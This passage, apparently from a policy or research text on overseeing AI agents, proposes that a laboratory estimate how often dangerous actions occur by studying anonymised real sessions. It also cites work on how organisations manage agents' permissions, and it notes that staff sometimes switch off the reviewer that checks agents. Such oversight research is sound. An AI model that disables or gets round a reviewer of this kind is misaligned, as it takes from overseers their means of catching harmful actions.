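Companies would also have to provide random samples of real sessions, with private details removed, so that the laboratory could estimate how often dangerous actions occur. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a related project that would document how organisations handle agents' permissions and where practice departs from policy. That would help explain failures that a test of the reviewer alone can't detect, such as when an employee turns the reviewer off to meet a deadline.
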